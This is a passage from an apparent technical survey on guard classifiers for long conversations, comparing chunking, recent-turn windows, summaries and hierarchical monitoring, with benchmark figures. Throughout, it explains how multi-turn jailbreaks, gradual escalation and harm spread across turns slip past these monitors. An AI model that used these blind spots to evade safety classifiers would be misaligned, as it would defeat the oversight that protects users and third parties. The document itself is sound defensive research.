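Their simpler remedy is chunked detection, which cuts the text into non-overlapping chunks of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words, runs the guard on each chunk and flags the whole text if the guard flags any of them (an OR rule). A 100-word harmful passage is 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but 78% of a 128-word chunk, provided no cut splits the passage.

Overlapping chunks reduce the risk that a cut will separate text that needs to be read together. ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) used them to test a small Meta classifier that accepts only 512 tokens at a time. It took the highest chunk score as the score of the whole input. This is equivalent to the OR rule, because the highest score reaches the threshold exactly when at least one chunk does.

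The other remedy, attention-head sharpening, leaves the text whole and concentrates the attention of the guard's heads that give more weight to harmful passages. Each head turns raw token scores into weights that sum to 1, and dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 shifts more weight to the highest-scoring tokens. The method works without knowing in advance where the harmful passage is, but it needs access to the model's internals, so it can be used only with open-weight guards.

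Chen and colleagues combined both remedies with a form of routing. The system first runs the guard normally and accepts the verdict if it is "unsafe". Otherwise it looks up the setting that worked best on separate data for texts of that length and type (prompt or response). It then runs the guard again with that setting, unless making no change worked best. The figures below are averages over six guards on their main test.

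| Measure | Unmodified guard | Chunking with routing | Sharpening with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on unsafe texts | 64.86% | 82.03% | 76.41% |
| False-positive rate | 16.92% | 29.40% | 21.94% |
| Tokens processed at 256 words, relative to one normal run | 1 | 1.44 | 1.48 |
| Tokens processed at 32,768 words, relative to one normal run | 1 | 2.94 | 1.76 |

Chunking raised scores by an average of 21.79 points across five test sets, and sharpening raised them by 12.56. These averages mix F1 with recall, because two of the sets contain only attacks and F1 means little without harmless texts. The gain from chunking was about 40 points for one of NVIDIA's guards and 26 for Llama Guard 3, but only 1.75 for Qwen3Guard in strict mode and slightly negative for PolyGuard. For one guard, part of the gain came from fixing the output format, as 88.1% of its normal outputs on one set of attacks could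 not be parsed.

A single fixed chunk size gave most of the improvement, raising the five-set average from 61.77% to 82.16%, compared with 83.56% for the full routing system. Chunking helped only above a certain length. At 256 words, the guards had a slightly higher F1 without chunking than with any chunk size.

The main drawback is false alarms, because each chunk is another chance to flag a harmless text, just as each repeated check is in a live conversation. At 32,768 words, the false-positive rate was 34.93% with 64 chunks of 512 words and 75.45% with 512 chunks of 64 words, compared with 14.22% on texts short enough to fit in one chunk.

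The rate would probably be higher still in real use, where nobody screens the small talk, because the researchers had already removed all filler that their screening guards flagged. Ghorbanpour and Fraser show what can happen with unscreened text cut into very small pieces. When LLaMA-3 judged Wikipedia comments one at a time, it caught 98.44% of the toxic ones, but only 28.35% of the comments it flagged were toxic. Since 10.78% of the comments were toxic, it must have flagged about 30% of the harmless ones. With an OR rule and independent errors, it would flag about 97% of harmless conversations made up of ten such pieces.

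In a live conversation, chunking can take less compute than one would estimate from the token counts. The text of a finished chunk never changes, so the system can store the verdict on that chunk and check only new text. If each chunk contains one turn, this is the latest-message classifier with an any-turn rule.

### What chunking cannot join

The inserted passages in *LongGuard* are harmful by themselves, so the guard can detect them again once chunking makes them a larger share of its input. When harmful intent is spread across the transcript, there may be no single harmful passage to find.

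If the angry man and the assistant write 300 words per turn, his opening message comes about 2,100 words before his question about a place to stay. Even the largest chunks, at 512 words, could not contain both messages. Neither message breaks a typical policy alone, so the guard would probably pass every chunk, and the OR rule would then label the conversation safe.

If a designer lowered the threshold enough for the guard to flag the first chunk, the guard would also flag people who write about a painful separation and never ask for anything worrying. The information that distinguishes them from the man is in the later chunks.

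Overlap does not help much either. If chunks have W words and a new one starts every S words, any stretch of up to W − S + 1 words is certain to fall within a single chunk. With 512-word chunks starting every 256 words, that is 257 words. Evidence spread over a longer stretch may be split between chunks, and in a conversation the pieces can easily be thousands of words apart. Larger chunks cover longer stretches but gradually bring back the dilution that chunking was meant to remove.

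*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) built 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with tools, and used a program to break each one into subtasks that look harmless. Three guard models then judged the subtasks one at a time, without seeing the original task or the neighbouring subtasks. On average, they labelled 97.32%, 96.51% and 97.00% of the subtasks benign. These labels are not mistakes, because the check was meant to confirm that the subtasks were harmless by themselves. But an OR rule would have to work with these verdicts. If a guard flags 3% of the pieces and its verdicts are independent, it flags at least one piece of a five-part task only 14% of the time.

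The routing system that Chen and colleagues built would be less limited, because it runs the guard on the whole text before it tries chunks. But only that first pass could detect distributed intent, and it suffers from dilution. *LongGuard* does not measure how well the first pass does this, since every unsafe text contained a passage that was unsafe by itself. Dilution may be even worse for evidence that has to be pieced together. In Chroma's tests, models lost accuracy faster with length when the relevant sentence shared few words with the question, and Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that implicit harm was harder to detect than explicit harm. Neither study tested harm spread over several turns.

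Attention-head sharpening keeps the whole transcript in one input, so the guard can still relate one turn to another. But Chen and colleagues chose the heads by how strongly they attend to a single harmful passage. No one has tested whether the same heads would pick out a sad opening message and a question about a hotel, neither of which is harmful.

A guard can also be trained on long inputs from the start, an option Chen and colleagues left out of their study. The ServiceNow researchers trained AprielGuard on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, though the typical input was shorter. Its roughly 328,000 training examples were all synthetic, and nearly half were conversations. Such training could teach a guard to connect distant turns only if the examples include conversations whose harm depends on that connection.

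## What is lost when only the most recent turns are read?

A recent-turn window limits dilution, because the latest message makes up a fair share of the input however long the conversation gets. The compute needed for each check also stops growing. But once the angry man's opening message has left the window, the classifier cannot recover it.

### Kinds of window

The simplest design keeps the last k turns, however long they are, so a single pasted document can make the input very long. Because the user and the assistant alternate, a ten-turn window holds only five user messages.

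A token window keeps the last n tokens, which caps the compute but lets the number of turns vary. If each user message has 50 tokens and each reply has 500, a 2,048-token window covers fewer than four exchanges, and about nine tenths of it is the assistant's text.

A cap per turn trims each message separately, so one long message cannot push out the others. Hu and colleagues cap each turn at 256 tokens, which leaves room for a typical message, since their test conversations average about 210 tokens per turn. If the cap keeps only the beginning of a message, it would cut off a question that follows a long document in the same message.

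A window scanner slides a window along the whole transcript, scores every position and keeps the highest score. Every turn falls into at least one window, but the scanner never compares two turns that are too far apart to fit in the same window. A recent-turn window works the same way if the system checks after every turn and flags the conversation if any check is positive, because the checks together cover every position.

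If a classifier keeps only the highest score, one spurious peak can flag a harmless conversation. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) proposes an alternative for a classifier that scores each token of an exchange and averages the scores over sliding windows. The verdict depends on the several windows with the strongest evidence for it, so an isolated peak counts for less. Training also penalizes uneven scores among those windows on harmless exchanges, where alarming keywords cause most false positives.

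A classifier that reads windows of turns could require two high-scoring windows before it flags a message. With three-turn windows, an alarming message appears in three successive windows, but only the first exists when the user sends it. The classifier therefore could not flag the message until the next check.

### Windows that nobody chose

Many systems use a window only because the model or library limits input length. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a family of open guard models, most guard models accept 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. HaloGuard's training inputs are at most 1,200 tokens long. The surrounding software has to cut longer texts, send them to another model or scan them in pieces.

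If the software cuts the beginning of the transcript, the classifier loses the earlier context. Cutting the end is worse for a check before the reply, because it removes the latest message. The classifier would then receive the same old text at every turn once the transcript exceeds the limit.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two small classifiers for prompt attacks, inputs meant to make a system depart from its developer's instructions. The classifiers accept only 512 tokens, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Like other chunked detection, this has difficulty when the evidence is spread across segments.

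Some libraries also limit how many turns a classifier reads. OpenAI Guardrails, a library that runs checks around calls to a language model, includes a check that asks a model whether the user is attempting a jailbreak. *Jailbreak Detection*, OpenAI's documentation of this check for the Python version, describes it as conversation-aware. The check reads at most 10 turns by default, and setting the maximum to 1 makes it a latest-message classifier. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* page for the TypeScript version also gives a limit of 10 turns. That version returns the text it analyzed, so a developer can compare it with the full transcript and count how often the window left out part of the conversation.

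An interface can also accept less context than the model behind it can read. Llama Guard 3 can read a whole conversation, as the TRACE researchers showed by adapting it. But *Llama Guard*, a page in Mozilla's documentation, describes an interface that takes one user prompt and, optionally, one reply, each as a single string. A developer who uses it as described is limited to a window of one exchange.

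The table shows how much of a conversation with 40 turns of 300 tokens each would fit within these limits.

| System | Limit | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | less than two turns |
| Mozilla's interface for *Llama Guard* | one prompt and one reply | two turns |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 1,200 tokens in training | four turns |
| OpenAI, jailbreak check | 10 turns by default | ten turns |
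| Hu and colleagues | 24 turns of 256 tokens | 24 turns, each missing 44 tokens |

Published scores may not show what is lost when a classifier reads only the most recent turns. In the benchmark for OpenAI's jailbreak check, every harmless conversation has five turns. Three quarters of the attacks in its pool come from a collection called Red Queen, whose conversations also all have five turns, according to Hu and colleagues. A ten-turn window drops nothing from any of these. GPT-4.1's ROC-AUC of 0.999 on this benchmark is therefore little evidence of how well it would classify conversations of forty turns.

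### Five turns against the full transcript

While testing DeepContext, their classifier with a recurrent state, Albrethsen and colleagues gave four other models either the full conversation or a sliding window of the last five turns. They measured F1 on a test set of 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations.

| Model | Full conversation | Last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 0.65 | 0.67 |
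| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None of the models did better with the full conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute this to dilution by the harmless early part of an attack. The effect was largest for Llama Guard 4, whose F1 of 0.42 is not far above the 0.34 a classifier would get by flagging all 1,010 conversations. The difference for Granite Guardian is small, and about six more detected attacks would account for it.

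However, the test set favors a short window. The attacks have a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations a median of four. The window and the full transcript are identical for any conversation of five turns or fewer, so those conversations cannot be used to compare the two.

In a seven-turn attack, a sliding five-turn window covers turns 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Of the 21 possible pairs of turns, 18 appear together in at least one window. The longest attack in the set has 49 turns, and the same window would bring together only 186 of its 1,176 pairs, or 16%. Albrethsen and colleagues report one F1 score for attacks of all lengths, so the table does not show how well the window worked on the long ones. They warn that a window size that works for some attacks may fail on others.

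Hu and colleagues ran a less direct comparison, with a similar outcome. Llama 3.3, a general-purpose 70-billion-parameter model, read only the last four turns and caught 36.2% of their jailbreak conversations, with a false-positive rate of 3.4%. The same model then analyzed the full conversations three times, once each for the user's intent, potential harm and known manipulation patterns. A majority vote of the three analyses caught 37.0%, with a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The instructions differed as well as the input, but the window was probably not the main reason for the low recall.

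Hu and colleagues' own detector caught 92.1%. They had trained it on 98,626 multi-turn conversations, which included most of the kinds of attack in the test set. Earlier turns may therefore mainly help a classifier that has learned to use them.

### A detector that works best on one turn

Researchers at the University of Louisville varied the window systematically in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, using an earlier detector called GradSafe. GradSafe works with gradients, which describe how a small change in each of a model's parameters would affect its error on a given text. It adds a short sign of compliance, such as "Sure", to the user's text and computes the gradient for that continuation. It then compares the result with a reference direction g, the average gradient for a set of known unsafe prompts:

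S(x) = cos(∇L(x, "Sure"), g)

L is the model's error in predicting the compliant continuation after the text x. The comparison uses only the parameters that best separate safe from unsafe prompts. A higher score means x affects the model more like the known unsafe prompts do.

The researchers adapted GradSafe to drop the assistant's replies, score the last W user turns at each point in the conversation and keep the highest score. With W = 1, it scores each user message alone. They also tested a version that joins all the user's messages into one text and scores it once. The attacks were the 537 conversations written by people, and the model was Llama 3.1 8B.

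The choice of harmless conversations strongly affected the results. The three-turn scanner reached an ROC-AUC of 0.98 against 183 synthetic chats about topics such as cooking and travel, most of them two turns long. Its ROC-AUC fell to 0.76 against 2,000 real chats with an assistant, taken from the WildChat collection and matched in length to the attacks. A threshold chosen on the synthetic chats flagged 8.7% of those chats but 90.9% of the real ones.

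The table shows the ROC-AUC against the WildChat conversations for several window sizes. It also includes two tests, one with a different model and one with 149 successful attacks by Crescendo, an automated method that escalates gradually from harmless questions.

| User turns per window | Attacks written by people, Llama 3.1 | Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 | Attacks written by people, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
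| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All, scored once | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On the attacks written by people, single turns worked best with Llama 3.1. Short windows still did better than the joined text in conversations with at least seven user turns, where the one-turn scanner scored 0.86 and the joined text 0.74. But the one-turn scanner caught only 51% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 10% of the harmless conversations.

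A short window suits GradSafe because the detector computes one gradient for the whole input and compares its direction with a reference built from single unsafe prompts. In a simplified case, suppose an unsafe message alone gives a gradient of length 1 that points exactly along the reference, for a cosine of 1. If the surrounding harmless turns add a component of length 1 at right angles, the cosine falls to 0.71. With a component of length 2, it falls to 0.45. Harmless turns can therefore hide an unsafe one without contradicting it, by changing the gradient's direction.

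This explanation works only if at least one user message looks unsafe by itself, as many of the messages written by people apparently do. Crescendo conversations mostly lack such a message, because the user's turns are neutral and formal. The harmful text tends to appear in the assistant's replies, which the scanner drops. Single turns gave the best ROC-AUC in that column, but it was only 0.50, the same as guessing. Longer windows gave values well below 0.5, which means that attacks tended to score lower than ordinary chats.

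With Qwen2.5, every setting performed close to chance, and the joined text did slightly better than the windows. The advantage of short windows therefore depends on the combination of detector and model, and the researchers advise rechecking the window size for each model family. They also recommend thresholds that account for conversation length, because a scanner's highest score tends to rise with the number of windows, even in harmless conversations.

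Qiu and Li got the opposite result with JDPI, which was more accurate on all of the user's messages so far than on the current message alone. The attacks in their test replaced words with agreed substitutes and spread the instructions over several turns. A single message may be meaningless without the earlier one that explains the substitution, so a one-turn window would remove evidence the classifier needs. The best window size depends on whether the test attacks contain a message that reveals the attack on its own.

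### What the running example loses

At turn 9, a five-turn window no longer contains the angry man's opening message, so the classifier cannot distinguish him from his harmless counterpart. Unless the system adds a note about omitted turns, the input looks like a complete, short conversation about travel that begins with a timetable. Such a note would not restore the evidence of his anger, but it would let a designer distinguish "harmless" from "harmless based on the last five turns".

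If the man wrote again at turn 11 that she must not know he is coming, the window would contain both that statement and his question about a place to stay. People refer back to what they said in ordinary conversations, which may be one reason short windows do as well as they do on test sets. But a user who has a reason to be careful can avoid repeating a revealing detail.

A nine-turn window would have kept the opening here, as would OpenAI's default of ten. But the opening would have dropped out of both if the man had asked about the weather and a restaurant in between. A long enough conversation will exceed any fixed window. Someone who complains about a former partner and then spends thirty messages planning a trip has the same effect on the classifier as someone who waits on purpose. A larger window keeps the opening for longer but increases dilution.

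### Repairing the window

One fix is to pin the first turns, for example by always giving the classifier turns 1 and 2 along with the last five. The input then still includes the angry opening at turn 9 and at turn 90. In the 40-turn conversation with 300 tokens per turn, pinning two turns adds about 20,700 tokens to the 57,000 that a five-turn window uses. Prefix caching can reuse the pinned turns if they come directly after the policy text, because their position never changes.

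Some indirect evidence suggests that opening turns matter. Hu and colleagues examined how their detector distributed its attention across turns in 500 harmless and 500 jailbreak conversations. In the harmless ones, the first three turns received about 40% of the attention between turns, while in the jailbreaks the attention was spread more evenly and shifted towards later turns. They think the model uses the opening to recognize ordinary topic-setting. High attention does not prove that these turns caused the verdict, but the pattern suggests that always including the opening turns would help clear harmless users at least as much as it would help catch harmful ones.

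Pinning the opening turns fails when the decisive turn comes later. Hu and colleagues' training data include 4,986 conversations that begin on a harmless topic and drift towards a harmful one over 6 to 34 turns, and 903 that contain a single harmful message at a random late position. In these conversations, the pinned turns are harmless and may make the classifier more lenient. If the man had first asked for a soup recipe and described his former partner only at turn 3, pinning two turns would have kept the recipe request but not the description.

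Keeping past flags takes almost no space, since the system stores only a label or score for each turn and keeps it after the turn's text has left the window. These flags work well for detecting a user who keeps rephrasing a refused request, a pattern that accounts for 4,657 of Hu and colleagues' training conversations. Each new version may look tolerable alone but suspicious after three earlier flags.

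Some common practices can hide earlier jailbreak attempts from a classifier. OpenAI advises developers who use its guardrails to add messages to the conversation history only after the guardrails have passed them, which keeps blocked messages out of the assistant's input. But if the jailbreak check reads the same history, it no longer sees the blocked messages, which are the best evidence about the user, and the next attempt looks like the first. A system can avoid this by keeping a separate record of blocked turns for the classifier.

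Flags do not help with distributed intent in the strict sense, because no single turn crosses the threshold that would trigger one. The man's opening message, for example, does not violate a typical policy. A system could instead store the raw score, perhaps 0.3 for his message and 0.02 for the twin's, and use it to raise the scores of later turns. But the score does not record the reason for concern, so it would raise the score of a request for a soup recipe as much as that of a question about where to stay near the woman's home.

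A system can use the window at every turn and also give the classifier the complete transcript at longer intervals, which preserves the original text of earlier turns. Re-reading after every tenth turn of the 40-turn conversation processes 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100 turns, or 30,000 tokens. With the window, the total is 87,000 tokens, compared with 246,000 for reading the full transcript at every turn. If the re-reads come after turns 10, 20, 40 and so on, doubling each time, together they always process less than twice as many tokens as the last one alone, but the gaps between them keep growing.

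The drawback is delay. In the example, the re-read after turn 10 would come just after the assistant has answered the question about a place to stay. The system can still stop the conversation or send it to a reviewer, but it cannot withdraw the answer. A system could instead trigger a re-read whenever the window's score is borderline. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a similar arrangement, in which a small model checks every request and a larger one decides the uncertain cases. But the trigger depends only on the window, so it would fire for both the man and his twin or for neither. Firing for both is acceptable if re-reads take little compute, since the second pass can tell the two apart.

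A re-read also has to relate distant turns to each other, and not every slow pass does. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends an overlapping window scanner for monitoring after the fact and claims it catches harmful requests spread across a long text. With 4,096-token windows that start every 2,048 tokens, a 10,000-token input needs about four passes. The first window would contain the man's first nine turns but not a question at turn 20, so the scanner could not connect that question with his opening. Reading everything in one pass avoids that limit but brings back dilution, so the re-read needs a model that stays accurate on long inputs.

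The last repair is retrieval, in which the system searches the older turns and adds only the relevant ones to the window. *LongGuard* gives some support for the principle, since recall rose when Chen and colleagues hid the filler around the harmful passage. But they already knew where the passage was, and it was harmful by itself.

A retrieval system has to find the passage, usually by comparing the meaning of the latest message with that of each older turn. For "where can I stay there overnight?", the closest match would probably be turn 7, the question about trains to the town. That turn resolves the word "there" but doesn't reveal the man's purpose. His opening, about a woman who has cut off contact, has little in common with a question about accommodation. To find it, the system would have to search for signs of the harms the policy covers, such as somebody trying to avoid the user, instead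 of text that resembles the latest message. It would have to repeat that search for every category in the policy, and it would find only the concerns that the designer thought to look for.

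## What does a written summary keep and lose?

Retrieval has to find the angry man's opening message again after it has left the window. A running summary instead carries a short account of the earlier turns into every check. After each turn, a language model rewrites the summary from the previous version and the new turn:

sₜ = g(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The function g is the summarizer, including its instructions on what to keep and how long the summary can be. The classifier can read the new summary sₜ alone, or the previous summary sₜ₋₁ followed by the latest turn in its original words. The second option works well for checking a message before the system replies, because the system can write sₜ₋₁ while the user is still typing. The classifier also sees the exact wording of a blatant request.

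*Slipstream* (2026), a paper on the summaries that AI agents write of their own work, points out that a summary can in principle keep information based on its meaning rather than its position. This is a summary's advantage over a window.

A summary has a fixed maximum length, but it can still cost more than the full transcript. Suppose the summary is 200 tokens long in the 40-turn conversation with 300 tokens per turn. The summarizer reads about 20,000 tokens and writes 8,000, and the classifier reads another 20,000. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the total cost is equivalent to reading about 80,000 uncached tokens. The equivalent figure is 57,000 for the five-turn window and 38,400 for the full transcript at the caching prices given earlier. At those prices, the summary becomes cheaper than the cached transcript only after about 110 turns.

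A system can also summarize the whole transcript afresh each time, or skip the summarizer and rearrange the turns by a fixed rule.

| Method | Input after turn t | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Running summary | the previous summary and xₜ | anything that any earlier rewrite dropped |
| Fresh summary | all turns from x₁ to xₜ | anything the summarizer overlooks this time, though the next summary can recover it |
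| Mechanical rewriting | turns copied by a fixed rule | whatever the rule leaves out, such as the assistant's replies |

Writing a summary from scratch requires processing as much text as classifying the full transcript. It probably suffers from dilution too, since the summarizer is also a language model with a long input.

### Choosing before the later turns arrive

The man's opening message doesn't suggest a journey. It becomes important only when he asks about a place to stay, and by then the summarizer has written the summary eight times. If any version left the opening message out, no later version can restore it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the same problem in AI agents, where discarded information never reaches the model again in that session. The paper adds that existing work is mostly empirical and gives no formal guarantee about what a summary preserves.

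Small losses add up quickly when a summary is rewritten repeatedly. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, independently of the others, it has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving 20 rewrites and a 13% chance of surviving 40. With a 99% chance per rewrite, it has an 82% chance of surviving 20. For a 90% chance of surviving 20 rewrites, it would need about a 99.5% chance of surviving each one.

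Real rewrites are not independent, because a summarizer that kept a detail once will probably keep it again under the same instructions. One would therefore expect a large loss at first and smaller ones later. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured this pattern in agents that work on one task for hours. These agents rely on compaction, in which the surrounding software asks a model to summarize the agent's history when it reaches a token limit, deletes the history and continues from the summary.

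In one test, the agent had to rebuild an existing program without copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the original in new code. These three rules appeared only in the first message, so they remained after a compaction only if the summary restated them. Another language model counted the missing rules.

| Summary | Rules missing, out of 3 | Share of rules remaining |
|---|---|---|
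| 1st | 0.92 | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% |

The first summary lost almost a third of the rules, although its instructions asked for constraints that should persist. Losses varied widely between models, with GPT-5.3-Codex dropping an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropping 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51. Some of the rise in the table may therefore come from which models were still running after many compactions, and not only from loss within each run.

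The summaries lost some kinds of constraint more often than others. Salle and colleagues also took 44 real coding sessions and extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. They suggest that a summarizer keeps what the agent needs to continue, while constraints are needed only "to continue correctly".

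The man's opening message is like those constraints, because an assistant can answer a question about trains without it. A summary written to help the assistant continue would therefore be a poor input for a harm classifier. But the coding results do not show how much a summarizer would lose if it were instructed to look for signs of harm.

Designers can also reduce the number of rewrites. Agents usually summarize only when the history nearly fills the context window. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives this trigger as ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the history's length in tokens, L is the model's limit and α is a fraction the developer chooses. A harm classifier could use a simpler trigger, such as every tenth turn, and read the turns since the last summary in full. A 40-turn conversation would then need four rewrites instead of 40. If each rewrite had a 95% chance of keeping a detail, one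 from turn 1 would have an 81% chance of surviving all four, although a rewrite covering ten turns may lose more than a rewrite covering one.

The first of those summaries would also come after turn 10, when the summarizer can read the angry opening alongside the question about a place to stay. This helps only if the decisive turns fall into the same group. If the man had asked his question at turn 20, the summarizer would again have had to judge the opening without it. Periodically rebuilding the summary from the full transcript removes accumulated losses, but each rebuild requires rereading the whole transcript.

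### Two summaries of the same conversation

*Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) gives an example of general-purpose summary instructions. The summarizer had to record, in at most 250 tokens, the client's main request and its status, names, verification steps, exact dates and amounts, commitments and the current state of the conversation. It was not told to record the client's mood or signs of danger, which is reasonable for customer service.

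The table shows invented summaries of the two example conversations after turn 8, first under instructions like these and then under instructions to record facts relevant to a safety policy.

| Instructions | The angry man | His harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | The user is planning a train journey to a town. The assistant has explained location sharing, class timetables and train times. No open requests. | The user is planning a train journey to visit a sister. The assistant has explained location sharing, class timetables and train times. No open requests. |
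| Safety-directed | In turn 1, the user was angry that a former partner had cut off contact and hidden her address. Has since asked about location sharing, sports timetables and trains to a town. Has given no reason for the journey. | In turn 1, the user described a surprise visit to a sister. Has since asked about location sharing, sports timetables and trains to a town. No sign of conflict. |

The general-purpose summaries differ only in that one mentions a sister. A classifier could use that detail to tell the conversations apart, but the man's summary gives no reason for concern. The safety-directed summaries keep the difference that matters for safety and are about the same length.

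Instructing a summarizer to look for danger can also cause false positives. It could describe the twin's plan as "intends to arrive at a woman's home without her knowledge", which is true of any surprise visit to a sister. A classifier given only that description could reasonably flag it.

The best evidence that instructions matter comes from a related task, predicting whether an online debate will end in a personal attack. In *How Did We Get Here?*, Hua, Chernogor and colleagues (2024) used discussions from a Reddit forum and cut off the last three comments, and the attack itself if there was one. Each discussion that turned hostile had a counterpart on the same topic that did not, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A GPT-3.5 model made the predictions from either the transcript or a summary of at most 80 words.

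| Input to the predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 60.0% |
| Summary from a general-purpose instruction | 58.3% |
| Summary from a short instruction to capture the course of the conversation | 58.8% |
| Summary from detailed instructions on tone and strategy, with examples | 67.3% |

The general-purpose summary was no better than the transcript, and naming the goal hardly helped. Only the detailed instructions made a clear difference. Summaries written to those instructions beat the transcript by just about seven of the 100 test conversations, but two smaller classifiers that the researchers trained also did best with them. Current models read long texts much better than GPT-3.5 did, so the advantage over the transcript may have shrunk. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) adapted the method to discussions on GitHub.

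Hua and colleagues wrote each summary once, at a fixed point near the end of the conversation. They note that live use would require new summaries as the conversation progresses, which would introduce losses from repeated rewriting.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

Some companies already use safety-directed summaries. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduces safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. They are meant for cases where one conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that looks harmless on its own. If the man had described his former partner on Monday and asked about trains in a new conversation on Thursday, a classifier given Thursday's full transcript would not see what he said on Monday.

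The work covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI says it may later extend to areas such as biology or cyber security. ChatGPT uses the notes only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long that is. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should take the note into account.

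OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use the notes when it decides whether to refuse a detail, calm the situation or suggest help. OpenAI does not mention a separate harm classifier that reads them, so the results show how a summary affects an assistant's replies, not how well a classifier would use the same notes.

OpenAI reports these gains in safe responses, from internal tests that imitate high-risk situations:

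| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

Only the second row concerns cases that require notes from earlier conversations. The first measures how well the model uses earlier parts of the same conversation. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the absolute size of the gains is unclear. A relative improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The company also does not compare the notes with the original text of the earlier conversations, so its results don't show what the summaries lose.

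In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. Factuality matters more when a note is kept after the conversation ends. The factuality average could reflect many small inaccuracies or a few badly wrong notes. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

### Summaries of summaries at Anthropic

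OpenAI's notes inform the next reply, while the Anthropic system described in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) helps human reviewers find misuse afterwards. Anthropic built it for computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets its Claude models operate a computer by clicking and typing. Some harms from this feature are visible only across many requests. A single request to click a button on a website looks the same whether it comes from a tester or from a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers.

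The system first uses a model to compress each interaction, meaning one input to Claude with its output, into a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. The original can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary records the user's intent, any real-world effects and details such as the languages used. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the types of use and possible harms, citing representative interactions so that a reviewer can look them up.

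The instructions also define levels of harm, with examples, and the model assigns a level in its summary. Anthropic uses this label to decide which cases people should review. Anthropic also tells the model to flag overtly harmful behaviour outside the definitions, and the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions did not cover. An ordinary classifier trained on a fixed list of categories may miss such cases. Anthropic runs the summaries alongside ordinary classifiers.

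This design avoids most of the repeated loss in a running summary, because each detail passes through only two rewrites, however many interactions there are. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a 90% chance of surviving both, compared with 13% after 40 rewrites in a running summary. But the first stage summarizes each interaction separately, so it can drop a detail that only a later interaction makes important.

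Members of Anthropic's safeguards team validated the first stage by comparing summaries with the original interactions, which came from internal attack tests and real use. They rated each summary on a four-point scale for accuracy, meaning no invented content, and for completeness. They found 96% of the summaries at least "mostly" accurate and 98% at least "mostly" complete. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the summaries, and current models may do better.

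Those figures are high, but whether they are high enough depends on the type of harm. If 2% of summaries lack something important, a user with 300 interactions has about six incomplete summaries. This hardly affects detecting a click farm, where the same behaviour recurs in hundreds of interactions. It matters more if a single sentence, such as the angry opening, is the only evidence.

The second stage is harder to validate. Reviewers read the report first and, if they agreed that it suggested a violation, checked the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. The team found the reports highly reliable and measured precision and recall against the reviewers' judgments, but published no figures for either. As described, the procedure is also better at catching false alarms than misses, because reviewers would not open the originals if a report made harmful use look innocent. Sumers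 and colleagues call the work early research with room to improve.

### Copying the user's turns into one prompt

A mechanical rule cannot misjudge what matters, because it does not judge at all. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, trains guard models on conversations that a short program has turned into a single prompt. M2S stands for multi-turn to single-turn. The program copies every user message word for word and drops all of the assistant's replies. It uses one of three templates:

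- Hyphenize puts a hyphen before each message, like a bulleted list.
- Numberize numbers the messages.
- Pythonize writes them as variables in a piece of code in the style of the Python programming language.

For the angry man, the result at turn 9 would be a list of his five messages, starting with the opening. The list fully preserves the difference from the twin, and the opening makes up a larger share of the text because the assistant's replies are left out. Unlike a fixed-length summary, the list still grows with the conversation.

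Kim drops the replies, arguing that harmful intent is mainly in the user's messages and that the replies add many tokens. Kim also lists the omission as a limitation, since a reply can show that the assistant has begun to comply. Dropping replies can also remove ordinary context. If the assistant had suggested the town and the man had answered "yes, that one", the list would not identify the place.

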